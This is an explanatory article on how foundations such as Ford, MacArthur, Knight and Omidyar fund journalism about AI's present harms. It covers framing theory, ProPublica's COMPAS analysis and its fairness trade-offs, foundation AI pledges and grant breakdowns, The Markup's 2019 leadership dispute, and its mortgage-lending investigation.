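# How tech-accountability foundations fund reporting on AI's present harms

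## Two ways of framing AI risk, and the foundations behind one of them

Several large foundations pay for journalism about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) and other automated systems already do to people. They fund nonprofit newsrooms, individual reporters and established newspapers to cover subjects such as biased software, surveillance, working conditions and the power of large technology companies. The best-known of these donors are the Ford, MacArthur, Knight and Open Society foundations and Omidyar Network. "Tech-accountability foundation" is an informal label for a foundation that funds scrutiny of technology companies and automated decisions. Other donors fund AI work to reduce the chance of a large-scale disaster, and some of them also pay for journalism.

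The two groups tend to support different ways of presenting AI. Stories that use the present-harm framing focus mainly on harm AI is already causing, such as discrimination, surveillance, bad working conditions and concentrated corporate power. In a typical example from March 2021, a reporter at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, found that hundreds of universities used software to predict which students would fail to graduate in their chosen major. According to The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021), four large universities fed students' race into the software, which rated Black students as high risk at up to four times the rate of white students.

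Stories that use the catastrophic-risk framing present AI mainly as a possible cause of large-scale disaster, including loss of human control and human extinction. News outlets around the world ran such stories in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies had signed it.

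Framing is a term from communication research. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", so that a text promotes a particular definition of a problem, explanation of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the experimenters described a programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent of subjects preferred it to a gamble, but only 22 percent did when the experimenters described the same programme as letting 400 people die. Frames also work by omission, since readers can hardly weigh an alternative account of a problem if they never see it. But Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

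Agenda-setting is the influence of news on which issues people think about, rather than on their opinions about those issues. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The agenda-setting function of mass media*, argued that readers learn how important an issue is from how much news there is about it and where it appears. If this is right, a donor who pays for more stories about biased software could change readers' priorities without editing any of them.

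The two framings overlap. A story about military targeting software may cover both civilians whom the software has wrongly marked as fighters and the danger that automated weapons escalate a war faster than commanders can react. A story about corporate power may cover both how a few AI companies treat their workers and customers today and whether competition pushes those companies to release systems that nobody can control. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, note that public debate about AI concerns both a vaguely defined future and an observable present. Yet one of the four risks they searched for in news articles, cyber-war and cyber-crime, belongs to both. The two definitions therefore depend heavily on the word "mainly", and two careful readers could sort the same article differently. Much AI news fits neither framing. Nielsen, in *How news coverage,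 often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a British study in which nearly 60 percent of articles on AI were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements.

### "Machine Bias" and algorithmic accountability reporting

The best-known story in the present-harm framing is "Machine Bias", which the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published in May 2016. It is also the standard example of what the scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos named algorithmic accountability reporting, which is journalism that investigates how automated systems make decisions about people and whom they harm. In *The Algorithms Beat*, Diakopoulos writes that such stories usually start from discrimination, a wrong prediction or classification, a breach of law or social norms, or misuse of a system by the people who run it.

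ProPublica's "Machine Bias" is about COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, sold it to courts and prison authorities across the United States. COMPAS draws on 137 questions, none of which asks about race, and Northpointe kept the calculation secret. The article opens with two arrests in Florida. An 18-year-old Black woman had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and a white man with convictions for armed robbery had shoplifted tools worth about the same. COMPAS rated her a high risk and him a low risk. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was serving an eight-year sentence for another theft.

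To find out whether such cases were typical, the reporters needed scores and outcomes for thousands of people. They chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their method. Through a public records request, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, downloaded around 80,000 criminal records, and matched the two sets by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong. They then counted who had been booked into jail for a new offense within two years, so their figures reflect whom the police arrest as well as who commits crimes. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people, and they treated any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending.

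| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share scored as higher risk (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those who did reoffend, share scored as low risk (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those scored as higher risk, share who reoffended (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |
| Share of the whole group who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |

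ProPublica based its story on the first two rows. COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants, and it made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants. The story's subheading called the software "biased against blacks".

Northpointe rejected that conclusion, basing its argument on the third row. It argued that a given score meant about the same thing whatever the defendant's race, because people with higher scores reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* accused the reporters of choosing statistics that ignored the different base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the reporters had taken these into account. After they adjusted for reoffending, criminal history, age and gender, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score.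 When they counted only "high" scores as a prediction of reoffending, the gap in false positives grew to three to one.

Both sets of figures can be right, and simple arithmetic shows why. Let p be the base rate, FPR the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate and PPV the positive predictive value. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that these four quantities are always tied together:

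FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. A share p(1 − FNR) of the group reoffends and has a higher-risk score. For each of these people, (1 − PPV)/PPV others have a higher-risk score but do not reoffend. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group who are false positives, and dividing that by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

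Suppose a score treats two groups identically in Northpointe's sense, so that 60 percent of the people it marks as higher risk in each group reoffend, and that it also misses 35 percent of reoffenders in each. With Broward County's base rates of 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, the false positive rates are 45 percent and 28 percent. The difference in rearrest rates is enough to produce this gap, even without any prejudice in the program.

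Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) gave a more general proof in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They required that a score mean the same probability of reoffending in every group, that the average score among people who reoffend be the same in every group, and that the average among people who do not reoffend also be the same in every group. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. ProPublica had shown that COMPAS failed the conditions on average scores, and the program's defenders had shown that it met the condition on probabilities.

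This choice cannot be settled statistically. Researchers writing in The Washington Post (2016) called it a "subtle ethical question" about what fairness means. A judge who wants a score of 7 to indicate the same risk for every defendant will side with Northpointe. A defendant who stays in jail because of a high score, but would never have reoffended, has reason to care more about false positives. Chouldechova tried interpreting the Broward scores so that COMPAS was wrong equally often about both groups. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, higher-risk predictions were then correct 69 percent of the time for Black defendants and 59 percent of the time for white defendants, so the label no longer indicated the same risk for both groups. The county told ProPublica that it had not changed how it used the scores.

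*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the reporters assembled their two-year data set, which inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error also distorted the predictive values, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates on which the story rested, so the story's central numbers have held up well. Julia Angwin, who led the investigation, wrote in 2021 that it had proved the tool to be biased, but that is true only under one of the competing definitions of fairness.

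Some states used a different risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed. "Machine Bias" also disclosed that the foundation funded ProPublica, so readers could weigh the connection.

### Why newsrooms take foundation money

Investigations of this kind are slow and can end without a story. Angwin's team spent two years on "Machine Bias". Besides the usual work of learning the subject, interviewing people and fighting for public records, reporters may have to write software to collect data, design an experiment and run advanced statistics. Few people can do all of this, so most such projects need a team. Few journalists had the technical skills when Diakopoulos (2013) first set out the method in *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*. He warned of legal risks, because companies' terms of service often forbid outsiders from reverse-engineering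 their software, and American computer-crime law can apply to automated data collection. Some systems also change while reporters are studying them. Google, for example, typically alters its search algorithm 500 to 600 times a year.

Newsrooms now have less money for such work. Advertising used to pay for much of the investigative reporting in American newspapers, but since the mid-2000s much of that advertising has moved to search engines and social networks. Subscriptions have made up the loss at only a few big titles. An investigation also earns little for the newsroom that pays for it, because competitors can report the findings within an hour. Foundation grants fill part of the gap, and they also helped build the field's methods. The Knight Foundation and the Tow Foundation, for example, funded Diakopoulos's 2013 report.

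### The funders

A funder's legal form affects what it can pay for and how much outsiders can learn about it. A private foundation, such as Ford, MacArthur or Knight, usually gets its money from an endowment given by one person, family or company. US law requires it to pay out about 5 percent of its investment assets each year and to file a public tax return that lists its grants.

Omidyar Network combines a foundation with a limited liability company. It can give grants to nonprofits and also buy stakes in businesses that it hopes will bring both a social benefit and a financial return. This arrangement suits a donor who wants to support both startups and campaigns for regulation, but it makes the money harder to trace because the company does not have to publish a list of what it funds.

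In a pooled fund, several foundations combine their money and make grants jointly. A newsroom writes one application and doesn't have to please any single funder. Outsiders can usually see which foundations contributed, but not whose money supported a given story.

The main tech-accountability foundations have different origins. The Ford Foundation, which the car-making family set up in 1936, gives mostly to work against inequality. The MacArthur Foundation in Chicago, known for its "genius" fellowships, has a grant programme on AI. The Knight Foundation got its money from two brothers who owned a newspaper chain, and it has supported journalism for decades. The Open Society Foundations, which the financier George Soros created, fund human rights and democracy groups in many countries. Omidyar Network belongs to Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and his wife Pam.

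Of these fortunes, only Omidyar's came from the internet industry. That fits a pattern that The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) describes, in which donors who grew rich in technology mostly funded beneficial uses of AI, while foundations with older money looked more at its dangers. Omidyar Network did some of each, funding scientific uses of AI and groups that defend data privacy or press for regulation.

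Some donors concerned with catastrophe are exceptions to the pattern. Elon Musk gave money to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to prevent extinction and similar disasters. The Center for AI Safety got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Chronicle grouped these donors with Ford and MacArthur as sceptics about AI. It also disclosed that Ford, MacArthur and Open Society are among its financial supporters.

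## Which foundations pay, how much, and what they say it is for

Since 2017, groups of American foundations have announced three large joint commitments on how AI affects society: a $27 million fund in 2017, a pledge of more than $200 million in 2023 and a $500 million pledge in 2025. Journalism appears to have received only a small part of this money. Most of the publicly listed grants went to universities, research groups and campaigners, whose work reaches the news mainly when reporters quote it.

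Adding the three sums together would be misleading. Several foundations took part more than once, and a pledge is only a promise of future grants, some of which a foundation might have made anyway. Tax returns only partly solve this, because they do not necessarily show which grants a foundation counts towards a pledge.

### The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

In January 2017 five donors set up the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, later called an initiative. According to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network committed $10 million each, the Knight Foundation $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta $1 million each. About three-quarters of the money came from two fortunes made at internet companies, and Hoffman was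 also on Microsoft's board.

The donors wanted social scientists, philosophers, lawyers and others to have a say in how AI develops, alongside engineers and companies. They were interested in bias and accountability, but also in how engineers could keep the freedom to "innovate, create and profit". Neither they nor the foundations that announced the 2023 and 2025 commitments mentioned extinction or AI escaping human control.

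Unlike the later commitments, this one was mostly a single pot of money. Its governing board consisted of the three main donors and two university centres, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Of the first $7.6 million in grants, which Omidyar Network (2017) announced that July, the two centres received $5.9 million, or 78 percent, for work on criminal justice, self-driving cars and the quality of information in the media. The other $1.7 million went to seven groups, none of them a newsroom. They included AI Now, a New York research institute that planned to study bias, data collection and health care, and Data & Society, also in New York, which planned to study the human labour hidden inside automated systems.

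The Initiative began to pay for journalism in 2018, with a seed grant of $750,000 that made it the first funder of The Markup. It then spent another $750,000 on a competition for projects about AI and the news, which drew more than 500 applications. Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge* describes the seven winning projects, three of which involved reporting or training reporters:

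- Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation, planned a series of investigations into automated decisions in Latin America.
- The Seattle Times planned a year of reporting on automation and work, including who gains from it.
- The Craig Newmark Graduate School of Journalism in New York planned to train reporters at community outlets to investigate systems that affect immigrants and people on low incomes.

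The other four winners were building tools to search government documents, extract data from public contracts, check claims on WhatsApp in India and detect fake video or audio. Reporters can use such tools on almost any subject, so they aren't tied to either framing of AI. The three reporting projects closely fit the present-harm framing.

Even if the whole competition counts as journalism, these two sums total $1.5 million, or 5.6 percent of the original $27 million. The figure for reporting is lower, because the four tool-builders shared the prize money.

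Several dozen outsiders helped the donors pick the winners by reviewing applications. They included journalists from The Washington Post, the Associated Press and Wired, and employees of Google, Microsoft, Apple and DeepMind. One reviewer worked for The Seattle Times. The Initiative did not disclose in its announcement who had reviewed which application.

### The $200 million commitment of 2023

In November 2023 ten foundations announced that they were contributing more than $200 million to reduce the harms of AI and promote its responsible use. They were Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network, Open Society, Mozilla, Kapor, Packard, Heising-Simons, Democracy Fund and the Wallace Global Fund. They made the announcement on the day that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, named five areas where AI policy needed work, and they adopted the same five:

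- protecting democracy and rights
- using AI to improve people's lives
- giving workers more influence over it
- making AI companies more transparent and accountable
- developing international rules

It is unclear how much of the $200 million was new. The Ford Foundation's announcement gave no timeframe for the spending, breakdown by foundation or list of recipients. It described the projects under the five headings as examples of "ongoing work" that built on "years of investment", so at least some of the total was probably money the foundations were already spending. In practical terms, the foundations mainly promised to coordinate their grants from then on.

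Journalism was not one of the five areas. Some reporting could have qualified under accountability, since the foundations wanted to expose bias and monopoly power in the technology industry. But the announcement doesn't mention any newsrooms, so the announcement is weak evidence that the foundations spent more on AI reporting after 2023.

### Humanity AI

The third commitment is the largest. In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation and nine others launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. Six of the ten founders had belonged to the 2023 group: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard. The new members were the Doris Duke, Lumina and Mellon foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. Open Society, a member of the 2023 group, is not among the founders. Knight, which helped start the 2017 fund, joined neither of the later groups.

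Humanity AI supports work in five areas: democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Each member must make grants in at least one of them, as the Associated Press reported in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). Members can make "aligned" grants, choosing the recipients and paying from their own budgets as they always have, or they can pay into a pooled fund. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a charity, runs that fund as "fiscal sponsor", providing the legal status and bookkeeping that the project lacks. A recruitment notice, Perrett Laver's *Executive Director*, describes a steering committee of funders that sets the overall direction.

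MacArthur calls the $500 million "new investments", but outsiders can hardly tell whether a foundation would have made an aligned grant without the coalition. Lumina, for example, works on higher education and might have funded a study of AI in colleges anyway.

The sum is also modest for donors of this size. If the ten foundations paid equal shares, each would spend $10 million a year. Ford's endowment is $16 billion, so the 5 percent rule requires it to pay out roughly $800 million a year. An equal share would be a little over 1 percent of that.

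The MacArthur Foundation quickly published aligned grants of its own. Its *10 million to advance ai by and for people* lists eight. AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics received $2 million each. The Pulitzer Center, a Washington nonprofit that funds reporting by journalists around the world, was the only journalism organisation among the eight. It received $1 million, a tenth of the total, for its network of reporters who investigate AI.

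In May 2026, Humanity AI announced "more than $18 million" in the first pooled grants. It awarded $8 million that day and set aside the other $10 million for an open call, in which organisations would later compete for grants. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* gives the amounts, and the table below sorts them by main purpose.

| Main purpose | Recipients | Amount | Share of the $8 million |
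|---|---|---|---|
| Public participation | AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society | $3 million | 37.5% |
| Research and policy analysis | AI Now, Distributed AI Research Institute, Council on Foreign Relations, Partnership on AI | $2 million | 25% |
| Advocacy | Center for Democracy and Technology, Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, TechEquity | $1.5 million | 18.75% |
| Journalism | Pulitzer Center | $500,000 | 6.25% |
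| Education | Student Defense | $500,000 | 6.25% |
| Arts and culture | Kinfolk Tech | $500,000 | 6.25% |

The categories are rough. AI Now, for instance, does research partly to change policy, so it could also count as advocacy. The figure for journalism is firmer because the Pulitzer Center is the only recipient whose grant is for reporting. Its $500,000 is 6.25 percent of the money awarded and less than 3 percent of the $18 million in the headline.

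The largest project, AI Civics, will bring people together in public libraries to discuss how their communities could influence the use of AI. The project, a partnership with the Digital Public Library of America, has little to do with the news.

Humanity AI opened a $10 million funding call on 10 September 2026. Applications closed on 21 October, and Humanity AI appears not to have announced any winners by early December. Reporters are unlikely to get much of this money. The call covers only education, labour and culture, leaving out the coalition's other two areas, democracy and security (Humanity AI, 2026). Projects must also be "community-led", meaning that the people most affected by AI set the goals and run the work.

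Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million and excludes projects that only do research. A newsroom might still qualify, for example with a project that warehouse workers run. The call also invites artists to "confront dominant narratives about AI", which is closer to campaigning than to reporting.

Several of the funders openly want to change how people talk about AI. Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* said the endowment was looking for organisations "best positioned to shift narratives". MacArthur wants the public and policymakers to understand that Silicon Valley's plans for AI are not inevitable. In the May announcement, the funders promised to support "research and storytelling that make the case" for an industry that serves people as well as profit.

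None of this proves that a funder has interfered with a story. The stated purpose of the Pulitzer Center's grant is to help journalists report on AI "with skill, nuance, and impact", which doesn't commit anyone to a conclusion. But a donor who hopes to shift narratives has a motive to prefer some reporters and subjects to others, and this selection effect can influence the news without any change to the copy.

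### Six funders compared

The foundations also make grants outside their joint commitments. Their aims differ more than their joint statements suggest.

Omidyar Network has changed the most. In 2017 it described itself as an investment firm "dedicated to harnessing the power of markets" to improve lives. By early 2025 it was backing antitrust lawsuits against Google, had helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, and had bought a stake in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Mike Kubzansky, then its chief executive, called for "seat belts and catalytic converters" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), meaning things like tools to detect deepfakes and audit AI models. Omidyar Network pays for AI journalism partly through programmes for individual reporters, who may end up covering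 disputes in which their funder has taken a side.

The MacArthur Foundation concentrates its money on a few large programmes it calls "big bets". One of them aims to revive local news in the United States, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. In October 2025 MacArthur was hiring a director for another, AI Opportunity, which aims to widen the group of people who create, use and benefit from AI, especially at work. This moves its emphasis from AI's harms towards its benefits, but MacArthur still funds scrutiny of AI through grants to AI Now and the Pulitzer Center. It also helped fund The Markup's launch.

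Ford's approach follows from its concern with inequality. In 2023 Darren Walker, then its president, praised grantees who "illuminate the uneven social impacts of AI", which comes close to defining the present-harm framing. Ford was also an early supporter of The Markup. Its stated aims have barely changed since then. When Humanity AI announced its first grants in 2026, Lori McGlinchey, who directs Ford's work on technology and society, called for fundamental rights to guide the design and use of AI.

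The Knight Foundation has long funded news, and AI is a smaller part of that work. It gave $5 million to the 2017 fund and $2 million to The Markup. Its page for the *Knight Cities Challenge* (2026) lists journalism, the arts, information and society, and community impact as the foundation's main programmes, with none devoted to AI. The same page links to an announcement of $36.5 million in emergency money from several foundations for American public media, more than twenty times what the Pulitzer Center received from MacArthur and Humanity AI together. Much of foundations' support for reporting on AI may come through general funding of this kind, since a well-funded newsroom can assign a reporter to AI without a special grant.

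Open Society has the least visible role. The 2023 group gave no figure for Open Society's contribution, so readers can tell little from the foundation's membership about what it spends on AI, let alone on journalism about AI. Its interest in democracy and human rights matches the first of the group's five areas.

Craig Newmark Philanthropies took part in none of the three commitments, but it made the largest journalism gift on this record. Newmark founded craigslist, a classified advertising website that competed with newspapers for customers. According to the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's *AI Initiative Incubates The Markup, a New Investigative Journalism Venture*, Newmark gave The Markup $20 million, ten times as much as Knight. The journalism money from the 2017 fund, MacArthur's aligned grants and Humanity AI's pool totals at most $3 million, so Newmark's gift was nearly seven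 times as large. However, The Markup covers technology in general, and the gift dates from 2018, well before the public excitement about chatbots.

The headline totals are therefore a poor measure of how much money reaches reporters. One donor with a particular interest in news can fund more reporting than ten foundations with broad AI programmes.

### Paying the experts whom reporters quote

Foundations also influence news coverage by funding researchers. Reporters on deadline need experts who can explain complicated AI stories, preferably ones who don't work for the company involved. Foundations pay for much of the independent research on AI's social effects, so they help determine which experts are available. A research group with secure funding can publish reports that become news stories, employ people to brief journalists, and keep its experts when companies offer them far higher salaries.

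AI Now has had such support for years. It received a grant in the 2017 fund's first round, and later $2 million from MacArthur and $500,000 from Humanity AI's pool. Those two later grants total $1 million more than the Pulitzer Center got from the same sources. MacArthur's grant is for research on AI and national security, and the pooled grant is for policy work on labour, climate and government. Neither is mainly for media work, but research on such subjects gives reporters findings and people to interview.

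In May 2026, Humanity AI announced a $500,000 grant to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded DAIR in 2021 after a public break with Google over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In an October 2026 interview with the American news programme Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru argued that claims of existential risk are overblown. She said that AI executives advertise their products as "superintelligent" instead of discussing how unreliable those products are, and that they lobby to regulate themselves so that they will not be liable under existing laws.

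Democracy Now! asks its audience for donations and says it relies on them to do its work. The second route doesn't depend on who funds the newsroom. An outlet that refused all foundation money could still interview an expert whose institute depends on foundation grants. A strict firewall, meaning a rule that funders have no say in what a newsroom assigns, writes or publishes, would make no difference either, because no funder has approached the newsroom. Readers may also miss the connection, since news stories usually name an expert's employer but seldom the employer's donors.

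Gebru already held such views when the foundations chose to support her. In 2018, before DAIR existed, she and the researcher Joy Buolamwini published a well-known study that found commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. If the foundations have an influence here, it comes from choosing which critics to support, which gives those critics more time and staff than they would otherwise have and makes them easier for reporters to find.

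The size of that effect is unknown. Measuring it would require comparing how often reporters quoted these groups before and after large grants, and adjusting for foundations' preference for funding people who are already prominent. Gebru was famous before DAIR opened, so many of these interviews would probably have happened without a grant.

Foundations also fund groups that are not critics of the industry. The Partnership on AI, which brings companies and campaigners together, received as much from the pool as DAIR did. The Council on Foreign Relations received the same amount for work on AI policy. Donors on the other side of the argument also use this route, as Open Philanthropy did with the Center for AI Safety.

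## Founding a newsroom: The Markup

Newmark gave The Markup $20 million before it had published a story. The gift was core funding, which an organisation can spend on anything it does, whereas project funding pays for one story, series, beat or reporter. A core donor leaves the choice of stories to the editor, but may still influence who the editor is and whether the newsroom has enough money to operate. The Markup is a good test of that influence because Newmark supplied nearly all of its launch money.

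### The launch money and the mission

The Markup (2018) announced its backers in September 2018. Besides Newmark's gift and Knight's $2 million, it had a combined $1 million from Ford, MacArthur and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. Newmark's gift made up 87 percent of the $23 million total.

The Markup had three founders. Julia Angwin became editor-in-chief, and Jeff Larson, a journalist and programmer who had worked with her at ProPublica, became managing editor. Sue Gardner, the executive director, had run the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia. Angwin told Schmidt (2018), in *Watch out, algorithms*, that she wanted a newsroom of 20 people, which would have been a big commitment for ProPublica, and that she and ProPublica agreed she should build it elsewhere.

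In its mission statement, The Markup said it would develop hypotheses and collect data to test them, as scientists do. It also said it would reveal "the societal harms of technology", "raise the cost of bad behavior and spur reforms". These aims can conflict, since a newsroom that tests hypotheses has to be ready to find no harm. Angwin preferred to tell readers how much evidence there was for a claim and where that evidence fell short. She did not want to return to traditional objectivity, which she called a "false god" because it led reporters to give weak and strong claims equal space.

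Angwin expected the launch money to last about four years. She ruled out advertising and said The Markup would not take money from companies or governments. Gardner planned to spend around two years testing other sources of income, as she had at Wikimedia, where small donations from many readers eventually covered its costs. She knew it would be harder for The Markup, because few people read investigations based on data.

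### The 2019 dispute

The founders had hoped to open in early 2019 with about two dozen journalists. By April they had seven editorial employees and a new launch date in July. On 22 April Gardner dismissed Angwin by email, and Larson took over as editor-in-chief. Five of the seven journalists resigned the next day.

Shortly before her dismissal, Angwin had asked Newmark in a letter to "review and intervene". The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) published the letter in *The Markup ousts editor in chief Julia Angwin, prompting resignations* (2019). Angwin wrote that Gardner wanted The Markup to be a "cause" rather than a "publication". She said Gardner rated job candidates higher the more negative they were about technology companies, and had urged her to run headlines such as "Facebook is a dumpster fire". Angwin argued that this broke the promise of data-driven journalism for which Newmark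 had pledged his money.

Gardner and Larson described a conflict about management. In CJR's *Here's what happened inside The Markup* (2019), Gardner said Angwin resisted performance reviews, travelled too much and had hired only three of the seven people due by December. According to Roush's *New Markup editor Larson* (2019), Larson wrote that the newsroom had no finished stories in reserve and no process for developing them, and that Angwin had refused management coaching. Angwin denied refusing reviews and said she had been in touch with a coach. Gardner said the headline was only a hypothetical example in a discussion of style.

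Both accounts may be partly true. Gardner had kept notes of the quarrels over management, and Larson confirmed that relations had broken down. But Gardner also showed CJR the spreadsheet she used to compare candidates, and agreed that it covered their views of the industry. She said she was looking for scepticism because much technology reporting repeats press releases. The accounts still differ on whether hostility to the industry improved a candidate's chances. The Markup had not yet published any articles that could show where it was heading. Angwin herself told CJR that the founders might have reached a compromise on advocacy.

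No obvious body could settle the matter. The New York Times' *Julia Angwin Is Out as Editor of New Tech Watchdog Site* (2019) reported that the company did not yet have a formal governing board. It legally operated under a fiscal sponsor, NEO Philanthropy, and Angwin planned to appeal to that charity's board as well. But Newmark was in a much stronger position, because if The Markup had spent its $23 million evenly over four years, the $3 million from the other donors would have lasted about six months.

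Two days after the dismissal, Newmark and five other funders announced they would "reassess our support". The others were Ford, Knight, MacArthur, Open Society and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative (TheWrap, 2019). They said they remained committed to The Markup's mission, which they defined as data-driven journalism. On 24 May Newmark wrote on Twitter that Gardner and Larson were "no longer with the Markup" (Roush, *Angwin in talks to return to The Markup*, 2019). It is not publicly known whether he had demanded their departure.

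In August The Markup (2019) announced that Angwin was back as editor-in-chief. All seven members of the original editorial staff were on the new team. Nabiha Syed, a media lawyer from BuzzFeed, became president, and she and Angwin would both report to an independent board. Knight was not on the list of foundations that still supported the project, though it appears on a later list of donors.

A firewall would not have prevented any of this, because nobody tried to change a story. By Angwin's account, the donors kept the newsroom from becoming a campaign, while by Gardner's they overturned a decision about an underperforming executive. Either way, the donors had a large part in deciding who would run the newsroom, and the editor had invited the largest of them to step in. Another donor could use the same power to remove an editor whose findings were unwelcome. A board can refuse a donor's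 request, but it cannot replace 87 percent of the budget if the donor then leaves.

Some of the publications that covered the dispute also shared funders with The Markup. CJR disclosed that Newmark had given it money and sat on its board of overseers. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism that had followed The Markup from its founding, disclosed past support from Knight.

### How the newsroom tested mortgage lending

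The Markup finally began publishing on 25 February 2020, with a newsroom of 19. Nieman Lab's *Big tech is watching you. Who's watching big tech?* (2020) describes its three-step method. Reporters first found or built a dataset to test a hypothesis. They then asked outside experts and the companies under investigation to look for mistakes. Last, they published the data and code wherever they safely could, with a long account of how they had done the work. Three months before publishing their first big story, about how Allstate set car-insurance prices, they sent the insurer their analysis and code.

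The best-known use of this method is an August 2021 investigation of mortgage lending. In 2018 one of its reporters, Emmanuel Martinez, had found that lenders in many American cities turned down Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. The industry replied that the public data lacked three essential facts: the applicant's debts relative to income, the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, and the applicant's credit score. The federal government then began to publish the first two, and The Markup tested whether accounting for them would eliminate the racial gap.

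Martinez (2021), in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, explains the analysis. The reporters downloaded more than 17 million records for 2019 and kept about 2.4 million. These were applications for ordinary loans, without government insurance, to buy a home in which the applicant would live, and the lender had either made the loan or refused it. The reporters then used logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how each of several factors affects a yes-or-no outcome. In simplified form, the model is:

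log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × (1 if the applicant is Black, 0 if white) + terms for the other factors

Here p is the probability that the lender refuses the loan, so p/(1 − p) is the odds of refusal. The values of a, b and the other terms are the ones that best fit the 2.4 million decisions. e^b is the odds of refusal for a Black applicant divided by the odds for a white applicant who is the same on every other variable in the model. The national model had 17 variables, including race, income, age, loan amount, property value, the two new debt measures, and the size and type of the lender.

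The gap remained. The odds of refusal were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants as for similar white applicants, 1.7 times as high for Native Americans, 1.5 times for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, and 1.4 times for Latinos. The reporters also found large disparities in 89 metropolitan areas. In Chicago, the odds for Black applicants were 2.5 times as high as for similar white applicants.

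The Markup told readers that lenders were "80 percent more likely" to turn down Black applicants, which overstates the result because the figure compares odds, not probabilities. If a white applicant has a 10 percent chance of refusal, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 1.8 gives a Black applicant odds of 1 to 5, or a probability of 16.7 percent. Refusal is then 67 percent more likely for the Black applicant, which is still a large gap.

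The same mistake is more obvious elsewhere in the analysis. According to The Markup, applicants whose debt payments took up at least half their income were nearly 46 times as likely to be refused as those with little debt. Lenders approved about 90 percent of white applicants with little debt. If they refused the other 10 percent, no group could be refused at more than ten times that rate.

The reporters sent their method to four industry associations before publication, and all four objected. In the *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending*, the Mortgage Bankers Association called the work "clearly biased in its premise" and complained of "pre-determined conclusions". It objected that the analysis ignored credit scores and credit history, and that it left out government-backed loans, which are designed for people with lower scores and small deposits. One lender,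 Fairway, said its own analysis took credit into account and found no significant racial gap.

The accusation of a predetermined conclusion is weak, since the reporters had added the facts that the industry had said would explain the gap. They also had a reasonable answer on government-backed loans, which have different rules and which federal researchers often study separately. The missing credit scores are a more serious problem. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which publishes the data, collects the scores but withholds them to protect applicants' privacy. On the relevant type of loan, Black applicants' median score was 35 points below white applicants'. Lenders are more likely to refuse people with low scores, so a model without scores will probably attribute to race some refusals that were due to credit. Martinez answered that the CFPB had still found higher refusal rates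 for people of color after accounting for scores.

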